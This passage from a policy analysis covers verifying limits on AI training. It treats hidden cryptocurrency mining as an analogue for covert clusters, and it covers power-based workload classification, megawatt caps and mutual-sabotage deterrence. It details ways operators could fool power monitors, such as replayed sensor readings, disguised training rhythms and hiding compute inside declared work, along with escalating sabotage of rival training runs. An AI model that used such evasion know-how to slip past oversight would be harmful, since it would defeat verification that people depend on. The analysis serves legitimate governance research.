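China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining was the largest attempt to stop a type of computing that uses a lot of electricity. Bitcoin miners run specialised chips around the clock in a race to solve a numerical puzzle, and the network pays the winners in new coins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing power fell from 44% in May, when the government announced its crackdown, to zero by July.

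China's share of Bitcoin mining was back to 22% in September 2021 and was still 21% in January 2022. Miners were unlikely to have built thousands of sites in a month, so the Cambridge researchers concluded that many had carried on in secret and disguised their internet addresses during the first weeks. They thought the miners had mainly used small, scattered sites and off-grid power. China's share in September was about 30 × 10^18 calculations a second. At roughly 50 joules per trillion calculations, a reasonable figure for the machines of the time, that would have taken 1.5 GW, more than any AI site on Epoch AI's November 2026 list.

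Those figures have a large margin of error. Cambridge located miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to a few mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings), and miners can fake an address to appear either inside or outside China. But other evidence also suggests that mining continued. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had about 14% of the world's Bitcoin mining again, citing the data company Hashrate Index, and that miners were using cheap surplus power in Xinjiang.

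It is unclear how much of this mining the authorities looked for and failed to find. Some local governments had electricity to sell and empty data centres to fill, and they may have chosen not to look. China's experience is therefore evidence that a national ban can fail, but weaker evidence that gigawatts of computing can escape a serious search. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if local officials wanted the business.

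Chinese authorities searched for hidden miners. Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for reporting them, and grid companies checked for unusual electricity use. Later in 2021, the communications regulator in Jiangsu province searched internet traffic for connections to mining pools and found about 4,500 addresses, which used an estimated 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 11 MW on average. A single building with that load would be just above the satellite limit, but the load averaged less than 3 kW per address, far too little to stand out in power records.

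Malaysia has had more success with electricity data. In November 2025 its energy ministry said that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had found 13,827 premises stealing power to mine cryptocurrency since 2020, at a cost of about $1.1 billion. At typical Malaysian prices, the average site used enough stolen electricity to run a load of around 80 kW for a year. The utility could find such small sites because the theft made the electricity entering a neighbourhood exceed the total on its customers' meters. Investigators could then look for the source, sometimes with heat-detecting drones. A hidden AI cluster whose operator paid for its electricity would not create this gap.

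Heat alone can mislead investigators about what they have found. In May 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit they suspected was a cannabis farm, partly because a police drone had detected a lot of heat. Inside they found about a hundred Bitcoin mining machines running on stolen electricity.

### How far the comparison with AI clusters holds

A cryptocurrency mining site resembles a training cluster on a meter and from the air because both draw a steady load and need similar cooling. An inspector looking for AI would have trouble telling them apart without going inside. The mining ban also suggests that a government cannot rely on electricity records to find many small sites, even where state-owned companies run the grid.

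Splitting up a training run is much harder than splitting up a cryptocurrency mine. Mining machines do not need to communicate, so a miner can put one in a garage and ten in a farm building with almost no loss of output. Chips training one model have to exchange their results constantly, over fast links if the sites are far apart. A miner also earns money from every hidden machine from its first day, but a few dozen hidden AI chips cannot train a frontier model. A search for clusters can therefore miss many chips and still succeed, as long as no group of them is large and well connected enough to train one.

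In other ways, AI clusters would be harder to find. Miners have to send their results to a public network, which let Cambridge estimate how much mining was left in China and let Jiangsu trace individual machines. A training run needs no outside connection, so nobody could measure how much hidden training remained after a ban. Most of the miners were also private businesses hiding from the state, while the most capable builder of a hidden cluster would be a state, which could order its utilities to stay silent.

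Chips may be easier to trace than electricity. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, because fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, and would use searches for data centres as a supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 15.7 million of 20.2 million such chips have known owners. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. At 1.3 kW each, a million chips would need 1.3 GW. That is far too much to hide at one site, but if the chips were spread over 130 sites, each site would need only 10 MW.

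## Measuring what a cluster does and limiting how much it can train

Inspectors who know where a cluster is can put their own meters on it, which would give them much better data than the utility records and satellite images they must rely on to find hidden sites. They could use the readings to confirm that the chips are off, to tell whether the chips are training a model or running inference, or to limit training by holding the site to a fixed number of megawatts. Confirming that chips are off is fairly easy. Researchers can also recognise training from its power draw, though so far only on single chips and in simulations. A megawatt limit is simple to check but imprecise, because the amount of training a megawatt supports grows every year.

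### Checking that the chips are off

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would bring nearly all AI chips into declared sites. Under a clause that *How to Catch a GPU* highlights, owners would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors would keep checking that those chips stayed off.

To confirm that a cluster is shut down, inspectors need only a power reading close to zero. Chips without power cannot compute, so inspectors don't have to see the operator's code or interpret a pattern of power use. But they have to decide how close to zero is close enough. Suppose a 100 MW site shuts down and inspectors accept readings of up to 1 MW, to allow for lighting, security and fire protection. That 1 MW could secretly run about 770 H100s, which could do 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, twice the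 draft treaty's limit for a training run. Inspectors would therefore do better to meter the cables that feed the chip racks, which should carry no power during a shutdown.

An operator might also power the chips with electricity that bypasses the meter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends searching for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and checking the meter readings against the site's cooling equipment and heat output. It also proposes tamper-evident cases for the meters. The operator could take apart a random sample of the meters to check for spying equipment, and inspectors would read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants.

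A power reading of zero doesn't prove that the chips are still there. The draft treaty would therefore require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and would count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras.

A shutdown is also easy to reverse, which makes it more acceptable to owners, but a government that abandoned the treaty could have its clusters training again within days. The draft treaty's commentary acknowledges that this "breakout" might be too quick for others to prevent if the chips still exist. It estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the chips and the factories that make them were gone. A shutdown would also cut people off from any permitted services the data centres ran. *How to Catch a GPU* treats complete shutdown as a last resort,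 and most research on power measurement aims to make it unnecessary.

### Why training and inference draw power differently

A chip that is training repeats three steps. The forward pass runs data through the model, the backward pass works out how each parameter should change, and the optimiser update changes the parameters. During inference, the chip does only forward passes. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the optimiser update is the easiest step to recognise. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's power draw dips briefly and deeply.

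During training, the chips in a cluster work in lockstep, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference doesn't produce this pattern, because the servers add new requests and drop finished ones at every step.

Workload classification means using outside measurements, such as power draw, to infer what kind of computation a cluster is running. An inspector could take the measurements from the chips' own sensors, from the cables that feed individual chips, or from the site's main supply. Measurements close to the chip show more detail but require many more sensors. The chips' own sensors are the cheapest to use, but their readings pass through the operator's software, which could replay old readings in place of current ones.

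### What the tests have achieved

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' sensors to detect training. Their classifier reached about 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but it caught only 43% of training when the operator used the most effective disguise.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip, so the operator's software could not alter the readings. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen AI models and twenty-five other conditions, including an idle chip. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then tried four ways of making training look like inference. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, even when its training data included no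 examples of that disguise. Under the fourth it caught 48–88%, which rose to at least 98% after they added a rule to detect the dip in power during the optimiser update. Each disguise also slowed the training, by between 28% and 69%.

A classifier of this kind has to recognise disguises that nobody has thought of yet. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that avoids this problem. Inspectors record a chip's current while it does only its declared work, and later raise an alarm if the current looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which the chip alternated between training and inference, typically within three seconds.

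The method depends on the operator doing no training while the inspectors record. If it does a little, the monitor learns to accept training as normal and can then miss hidden training without raising any false alarms that would warn the inspectors. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some known training, and in Kimpson's experiments this test exposed one such failure but not another.

The method also produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, monitors on every chip at Meta's 83,000-chip site would produce more than 9,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at the same moment, which a real training run would cause and random errors would not.

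A meter on the site's main supply avoids the need for thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's power draw and searched it for the rhythm of training. That rhythm drifts as slow or overheated chips hold up the others, so simple tests that look for one fixed frequency fail. They instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a faint signal as its frequency changes. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so ordinary billing meters are far too slow.

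| Where the measurement comes from | Tested on | Main result | Against the best disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own sensors (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine types of chip | About 98% accuracy | Caught 43% |
| A probe on the chip's cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Caught 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| The same kind of probe, compared with recordings of declared work (Kimpson) | One H200 | Caught at least 99.9% of training | The same, if the recordings are honest |
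| The site's main supply (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulations | Caught at least 96% within five minutes | Caught 27% within five minutes, 87% within a day |

These results are better than earlier writers expected. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying work from measurements such as power draw would probably be difficult if a government was trying to deceive the inspectors, and more feasible if the inspectors had temporary access to its code. But none of these studies measured a real cluster during a frontier training run, and Kimpson's experiments used a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

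### How disguise and power smoothing spoil the signal

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried eight ways for an operator to blur the rhythm of training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle hid much, and its most effective version concealed training in 73% of five-minute windows. But real training runs last months, and when they combined a whole day's evidence, they detected 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped detection even with longer monitoring.

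Kimpson and colleagues tested the disguise on a model with only 30 million parameters and found that the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, which would turn a 90-day run into one of about 174 days. It is uncertain whether the same penalty applies to frontier models, but if it does, an operator that successfully hides a run still loses much of the benefit.

Power smoothing is a bigger problem because operators already have an innocent reason to use it, to protect generators and the grid. On one of Meta's large training clusters, Ardestani and colleagues removed the training pulses completely with software that gives the chips extra work, and this slowed training by less than 3%. An honest operator that protects the grid this way therefore erases much of the evidence that an inspector would look for at the main supply.

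Smoothing may not defeat the best detection method. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, filling in the quiet phases did not hide training from their method at any setting they tried. But they have not tested the method on power data from a real cluster, where Meta's smoothing software appears to work very well, and they did not simulate batteries large enough to flatten the load entirely. If a cluster uses batteries, inspectors could put a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. They could not meter the smoothing separately if it came from extra work on the chips. A treaty might have to require cluster operators to turn the smoothing software off during inspections. Cluster operators could do this easily, but some grid operators might not allow it.

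Ordinary work can also look like training. A site that runs inference in large batches may repeat the same steps in a regular cycle, and chips' power-management systems have their own rhythms. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors keep a list of the known rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. A dishonest operator who knew what was on the list could exploit it.

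*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may converge and come to look alike, which would make the distinction between them less useful. Developers already use much of their training computation to have models generate practice attempts, which is inference. An inspector at a site doing this might correctly classify most of the work as inference and still miss that its purpose was to train a more capable model.

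### How much computing a power reading can miss

Even with a perfect classifier, inspectors would not know how large a training run was, which matters if a treaty allows small runs and bans large ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes compute accounting, in which the operator declares all the work its chips have done. Inspectors then re-run random samples on chips they trust, and use power meters and other sensors to check that the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing the site could have done. Power sensors belong to one of the report's six layers of verification. The other five are security features built into chips, taps on the network, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

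Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computing an operator could hide from a power meter. The energy a chip uses is the sum of three parts:

E = r_d·C_d + r_h·C_h + E_0

C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the average energy each kind of operation uses, and E_0 is the energy the machine uses regardless of its work. An inspector measures E and has the operator's word for C_d. The other quantities depend on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so the inspector knows them only within a range. The most that the operator can hide is therefore

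C_h = [(r_d,max − r_d,min)·C_d + (E_0,max − E_0,min)] / r_h,min

The operator runs its declared work on as little electricity as possible, lets the inspector assume that the work needed more, and uses the difference for hidden work. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements of Nvidia's older A100 chips that an operator could hide at most 1.16 times as much work as the machine's full declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. Real schedules may be unable to reach this upper bound, but one they designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. The upper bound fell to 0.059 if inspectors could impose further restrictions, including re-running the declared work under the conditions they had observed.

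Running at full theoretical speed for 90 days, a 100 MW site full of H100s could do about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the lowest of these figures, 5.9%, also holds for a site of that size, it could hide about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if only a third of the hidden work were useful training, that third would be more than ten times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Power readings from a large site could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but they are far too imprecise to enforce one of 10^24.

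### Turning a training limit into megawatts

A regulator could skip classification altogether and simply limit how much power a site may use. The amount of training that a given supply allows is

FLOP = (P ÷ p) × s × u × t

P is the site's power and p is the power per chip, so P ÷ p is the number of chips. s is a chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed it achieves, and t is the length of the run in seconds. For H100s, p is about 1.3 kW and s is about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, a 100 MW cluster of about 77,000 chips would do roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

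*How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals for international agreements, which differ widely on where to set the limit. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ban above 10^25. Proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would both ban runs above 10^27 and require a licence above 10^25. A recent frontier run uses about 10^26 FLOP, so a ban above 10^24 or 10^25 would stop current frontier training, while a ban above 10^27 would allow considerably larger models.

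| Limit on one run | Power needed for 90 days, on H100s | Time for a 10 MW site of H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.5 MW | 4 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5 MW | 43 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 480 MW | 12 years |

Undeclared sites start to become hard to find below 10 MW, so inspectors cannot enforce the two lower limits, 0.5 and 5 MW, by looking for unusual electricity use. At declared sites, either cap would close almost every large AI data centre, including those that only run inference. A cap of 480 MW is more practical because it would affect only a few very large sites, and anyone who secretly exceeded it would have to hide a site many times larger than 10 MW. Without a cap, the computers at New Carlisle could perform 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks, even if they were no better than H100s.

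The power figures in the table are probably too high. The draft treaty's commentary assumes that developers train in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and achieve 50% of the chip's top speed. It calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Under them, each megawatt supports nearly three times as much training, so 170 MW would be enough for a 10^27 run. Newer chips lower the requirement further.

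A megawatt cap also limits only the rate of training. A developer held to 480 MW could train for 180 days and do 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A regulator that wanted to limit the total would have to cap energy, and on H100s a 10^27 FLOP run takes about one terawatt-hour. Megawatt caps suit limits on computing speed better, and two of the proposals include such limits. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 13 MW of H100s. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, at about 130 MW. At 35% utilisation, a cluster at Aguirre's limit would take 11 months to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at the lower limit would take nine years.

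A cap on each site would not be enough, because developers can already link distant sites into one training run. The regulator would have to add up the power of all the sites that could work together. It would also have to decide how to treat inference, which uses the same chips and electricity. A company that serves hundreds of millions of users may need far more than 480 MW for inference alone.

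*How to Catch a GPU* compares the measures in eight proposals, and an electricity cap is not among them. The closest measures are remote off switches and limits on the speed of individual chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer to target training more directly, by letting groups of perhaps 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only very slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough for the text that users send and receive, but much too slow for the data exchanges a large training run needs. A site could then use any amount of power for inference.

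### Why a fixed cap loosens over time

Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips do 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. At that rate, a 100 MW cap that allowed 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would allow about 9 × 10^26 after three years and 2 × 10^27 after five. After about eight years, a 10^27 run would need only 10 MW, so an undeclared site might be able to do it unnoticed.

Real clusters may improve a little more slowly. Ardestani and colleagues estimated that Meta's 150 MW site could hold either 108,000 H100s or 86,000 of the newer GB200 chips, and that the GB200s would do 1.9 times as much training. Nvidia announced the two chips two years apart, so the gain is just under 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed power cap would still allow almost five times as much training after five years.

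An owner can also get more out of the same supply by running more chips at lower power, as Meta does. Meta projects that cutting a GB200's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduces its power by 17% but its performance by only 5%, and that a limit of 960 watts would give about 11% more training from the whole site. Lowering the limit further reduces the benefit, because every extra chip also needs network equipment and a share of a server. At 900 watts, the projected benefit is smaller than at 1,000.

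Better algorithms matter more than either of these. The draft treaty's commentary cites research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. Combined with the gains in hardware, that would reduce the megawatts needed by nearly fivefold each year. A model that takes a 100 MW cluster today would need about 10 MW in eighteen months. Single inventions can bring larger jumps: according to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

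To keep up with improvements in hardware alone, a regulator would have to cut the cap by nearly 40% a year. To hold the abilities of new models constant, it would have to cut the cap by about 80% a year, which would soon close the sites that run permitted services. To avoid this, the draft treaty restricts research into better training methods, a measure its commentary calls "controversial and normally a bad idea." Improvements in hardware are easier to stop, because they reach a site only when the owner installs new chips. A megawatt cap would therefore weaken much more slowly if a treaty also controlled the supply of chips.

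### Controlling power or controlling chips

Chips are easier to control than electricity because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors and dominates the specialised packaging that AI chips need. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that this concentration would allow a treaty's members to follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site and, in the worst case, to halt production. They could not do the same with electricity, because thousands of power plants produce it and a developer can generate its own with gas turbines.

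A limit on chips would also be more precise than a limit on power. A register that counted chips in H100-equivalents would take account of faster chips, whereas a megawatt cap would have to change every year. The draft treaty would require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared site. Sixteen H100s draw about 21 kW, as much as 17 American homes, so no search of electricity records would find them.

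Electricity is still useful as a check on the register, because smuggled chips would draw power even if they were not registered. Suppose a site declares 50,000 H100s. It should draw 65 MW at 1.3 kW per chip, or 70 MW at the 1.4 kW that Meta's figures imply. If inspectors measure 80 MW, at least 10 MW is unexplained, enough for about 7,000 more chips. A difference of 3 or 4 MW would fall within the uncertainty, so a smaller group of undeclared chips could escape notice.

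A power meter also does not depend on the security of the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading manufacturers' chips, and puts the cost of replacing four million insecure H100s at about $120 billion. Secure monitoring built into new chips is probably two to five years away, according to an estimate cited in the draft treaty's commentary. A few standard meters might be enough to measure a data centre's total power draw today, but metering each chip would be much harder and might require changes to the servers.

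The register and the meter are only partly independent checks. An owner can avoid both by putting chips in a small undeclared site, and a government that controls the inspectors' access can obstruct both. They are most independent when the chips come from a supply chain that the treaty's other members cannot watch, which may be true of Huawei's chips, because a meter measures the power those chips draw as accurately as it does for Nvidia's.

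But the difference between the two companies' chips would make a megawatt limit hard to negotiate. Judging by the power needed per H100-equivalent at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia and at Colossus 2, equal caps would let an American developer do about two and a half times as much training as a Chinese one. China would presumably ask for a higher cap, and the United States would worry that Chinese developers would keep it after their chips improved. A treaty could avoid this dispute by setting its limits in FLOP or H100-equivalents and using megawatts only to check them.

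## Threatening a rival's power supply to stop its training

Power meters and megawatt limits work only if the government hosting a cluster lets inspectors in, and it will usually want the same restraint from its rivals in return. A government can also try to restrain a rival without any agreement, by threatening to wreck its training runs and preparing to attack its clusters' electricity supply.

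An agreement can combine consent among its members with threats against other countries. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for a moratorium on frontier AI. Its members would be willing to bomb a data centre in a country that had not joined and was breaking the limits.

### The argument for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known argument for using threats to restrain rivals. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper predicts a standoff over superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction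 (MAD) of nuclear strategy.

They reason that a state will see a rival's project coming, because frontier training needs huge clusters and most AI companies guard their secrets poorly. The state will fear the project enough to act, because a rival with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to disarm the state, and a rival that lost control of one might endanger everybody. The state will also be able to stop the project by sabotage. The rival will know all this, so it will either never begin an all-out attempt or agree to limits.

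The sabotage would escalate in steps, according to a summary in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Insiders would tamper with the model or its training data, and hackers would covertly spoil the run. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a cluster's cooling system or on nearby power plants. Missile strikes come last, and the paper calls them probably unnecessary. Attacks on electricity are therefore among the first steps that would clearly be sabotage rather than a software bug.

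*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, by the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney, estimates how likely the argument is to hold with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power, a 60% chance that, if so, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down if that happened. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The estimates are one person's judgement, but the argument can fail more often than not even when every step in it is likely.

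### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

Satellites can show a state its rival's gigawatt campus but not what the model inside can do, which is the main objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps. A developer could therefore advance without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act.

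Hendrycks has proposed a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Critics think that is too late. In *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025), David Abecassis argues that a state that waited for this stage would have almost no margin for error. AI's contribution to research also rises gradually, so there may be no particular day on which a developer crosses the line. Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win a state the right to inspect its rival's projects, but without inspections the state doesn't know when to make the threat.

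In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. States could start with ordinary espionage and negotiate inspections later. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down.

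The grid is only a partly helpful example. Americans would notice at once if their grid went down, so only the US response is uncertain. With automated research, a rival might also be unsure whether anything had happened.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Electricity use could help define that line, because a site that draws several hundred megawatts is hard to hide. But New Carlisle and several other sites would already be over the line, and many large sites mostly run inference. A government would therefore have to threaten war over sites that its rival regards as ordinary businesses.

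### Whether a state would dare

A state that fears a rival's project may fear the consequences of attacking it even more. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would therefore risk nuclear war even if it used only cyberattacks. They also say that governments see training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous, and MAIM requires those attitudes to change.

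Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, as they did with nuclear weapons, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for dominance through superintelligence as the real aggression, and sabotage as self-defence. They think critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. In their view, frightened states would attack even without MAIM, and a ladder of agreed steps gives those states milder options to try before war.

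That reply doesn't establish that openly preparing for sabotage makes war less likely. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected each government to watch the other's AI projects with something close to paranoia. In early 2026, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeated their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and added the practical objection that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

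The figures on concentration support Mazarr here. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's records held less than half of the world's AI computing power, so an attacker would need far more than a few strikes to destroy most of a superpower's capacity.

### Delay or denial

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that it would suffer too much harm if it succeeded. MAIM relies mainly on denial, which Abecassis doubts sabotage can achieve. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11% of the machines it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either. To threaten anything worse, a state would have to turn to punishment and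 attack targets unrelated to AI, with a much higher risk of general war.

A country could recover quickly from an attack on its AI computing. Suppose that computing doubles every ten months, as the capacity of the largest site has, and the attack destroys 90% of it. If the sites under construction still open on time, ten months later the country has 110% of what it had before the attack, instead of 200%. It is then less than nine months behind schedule, and after another ten months it is less than four months behind. The attack might frighten off investors, which would lengthen the delay. The attacker could also keep bombing new sites or destroy the chip factories, but it would then be fighting a long war.

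Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to rebuild, move its training to other facilities or put its clusters underground. Rehman and colleagues make the more basic objection that a government loses its project if it gives in to the threat, and loses little more if the rival carries the threat out, so it might as well refuse.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful without stopping a project. If a rival directs its threats at fully automated research, the developer has a reason to choose safer methods. Protecting clusters from attack takes money and time that could go into research. A government that builds fortified sites and refuses all inspection reveals its intentions. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that threats might slow or redirect a race, but they don't support the original prediction that nobody would dare to begin.

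### Why the nuclear comparison is weak

MAD is usually said to have kept the peace because each side could strike back after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM instead relies on striking before the rival finishes its AI project, so it doesn't require a state to survive an attack and retaliate, or even to know who sabotaged it. They compare MAIM to the American use of force against Iran's nuclear programme.

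Mazarr argues that this reverses what made MAD stable. Each side's safety would depend on being able to strike first, and whichever side reached superintelligence unharmed could then prevent the other from striking. Both would be tempted to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran has also become less reassuring. Five months after they made it, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and Iran hit power plants and data centres across the Gulf. Unlike Iran, both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

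Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, proposes that the United States and China promise to leave each other's AI alone, watch each other closely and make their societies harder to damage. It assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment gives one side absolute power. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, likewise want a more resilient AI industry. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

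| | Mutual sabotage (Hendrycks and Khoja) | Resilience (Mazarr) |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the rival | Dangerous projects will not be safe from us | We will not attack your AI |
| AI sites | Open to view and possible to disable | Dispersed, defended and partly concealed |
| Main danger | One state suddenly gains total dominance | Many separate harms build up |
| Spare transformers and on-site power | Make the threat weaker | Make an attack less tempting |

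Neither side discusses transformers, but the last row follows from their positions, which would lead them to give a utility opposite advice about the same transformer purchase. The resilience plan also has a drawback, because concealed and dispersed clusters would make any later treaty harder to verify. If Mazarr is wrong and progress turns out to be sudden, a government may also break its promise of restraint the first time it is seriously alarmed.

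### Electricity as the target

Attacking nearby power plants is a poor way to stop a cluster on a large grid. To force rationing of New Carlisle's supply, for example, an attacker would have to cause a shortage across much of the eastern United States, which would also affect homes, hospitals and water systems. Such a threat is hard to believe because the harm to civilians would far exceed the harm to AI. Attacking the substation that serves only the cluster would affect far fewer people.

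Either attack would rarely delay training by the six months that Delaney counts as serious sabotage, because the run could resume from its last checkpoint once the power returned. The exceptions are the loss of large power transformers that have no spares and repeated attacks like Russia's in Ukraine.

A temporary power cut leaves the victim with an undamaged data centre, which it can save by agreeing to terms. This is an advantage for a state that wants concessions, because it would have less left to threaten if it had already destroyed the chips.

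Accidental power failures make such signals hard to interpret. The Virginia event of July 2026 probably began with a badly fastened conductor. During a crisis between the United States and China, either government could mistake a fault like that for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, but a victim that mistakes sabotage for an accident won't learn that it has crossed a line.

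### Building in remote places

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise building AI data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer bystanders. Delaney lists the same measure for anyone who prefers mutual sabotage to an American race, and would also keep the sites away from important military and civilian infrastructure. A threat to attack would be easier to believe if few people would die, and the victim would have less reason to retaliate massively.

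Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by two scholars at the US Naval War College, reports that developers already plan to put 67% of new American facilities in rural areas because energy is cheaper there. Distance from cities protects people from the explosion, but if a remote cluster shares its power plants with a city, an attack on those plants still blacks out the city.

When a cluster runs on its own gas plant and has no grid connection, an attack on the plant doesn't cut off anyone else's power. Stopping the training run this way is often harder, though. Some developers use dozens or hundreds of small generators, so damage to a few would only slow the run. A cluster with both its own plant and a grid connection is harder still to stop, because an attacker would have to cut both supplies, and the grid supply may serve other people.

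Developers have little reason to build isolated sites with one power source and no backup, which would suit an attacker, because grid connections and spare generators also protect against storms and faults. A government would have to require developers to stay vulnerable, and could hardly do so unless its rival did the same under inspection. Such sites might therefore help to stabilise an existing agreement, but threats alone are unlikely to bring them about.

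### The law on attacking power plants and data centres

A government that attacked a rival's cluster in peacetime would first have to justify using force. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack, or with the Security Council's authorisation. Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a danger that might appear in a year or two. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A state that bombed a cluster to prevent a future superintelligence would make a similar argument.

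Once fighting begins, the law of armed conflict limits what each side may attack. The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. China and Russia have joined it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but its basic rules on targets bind them as customary law. Power plants and data centres are normally civilian objects, which no one may attack. They become lawful targets if they contribute effectively to military action and if destroying or disabling them offers a definite military advantage at the time.

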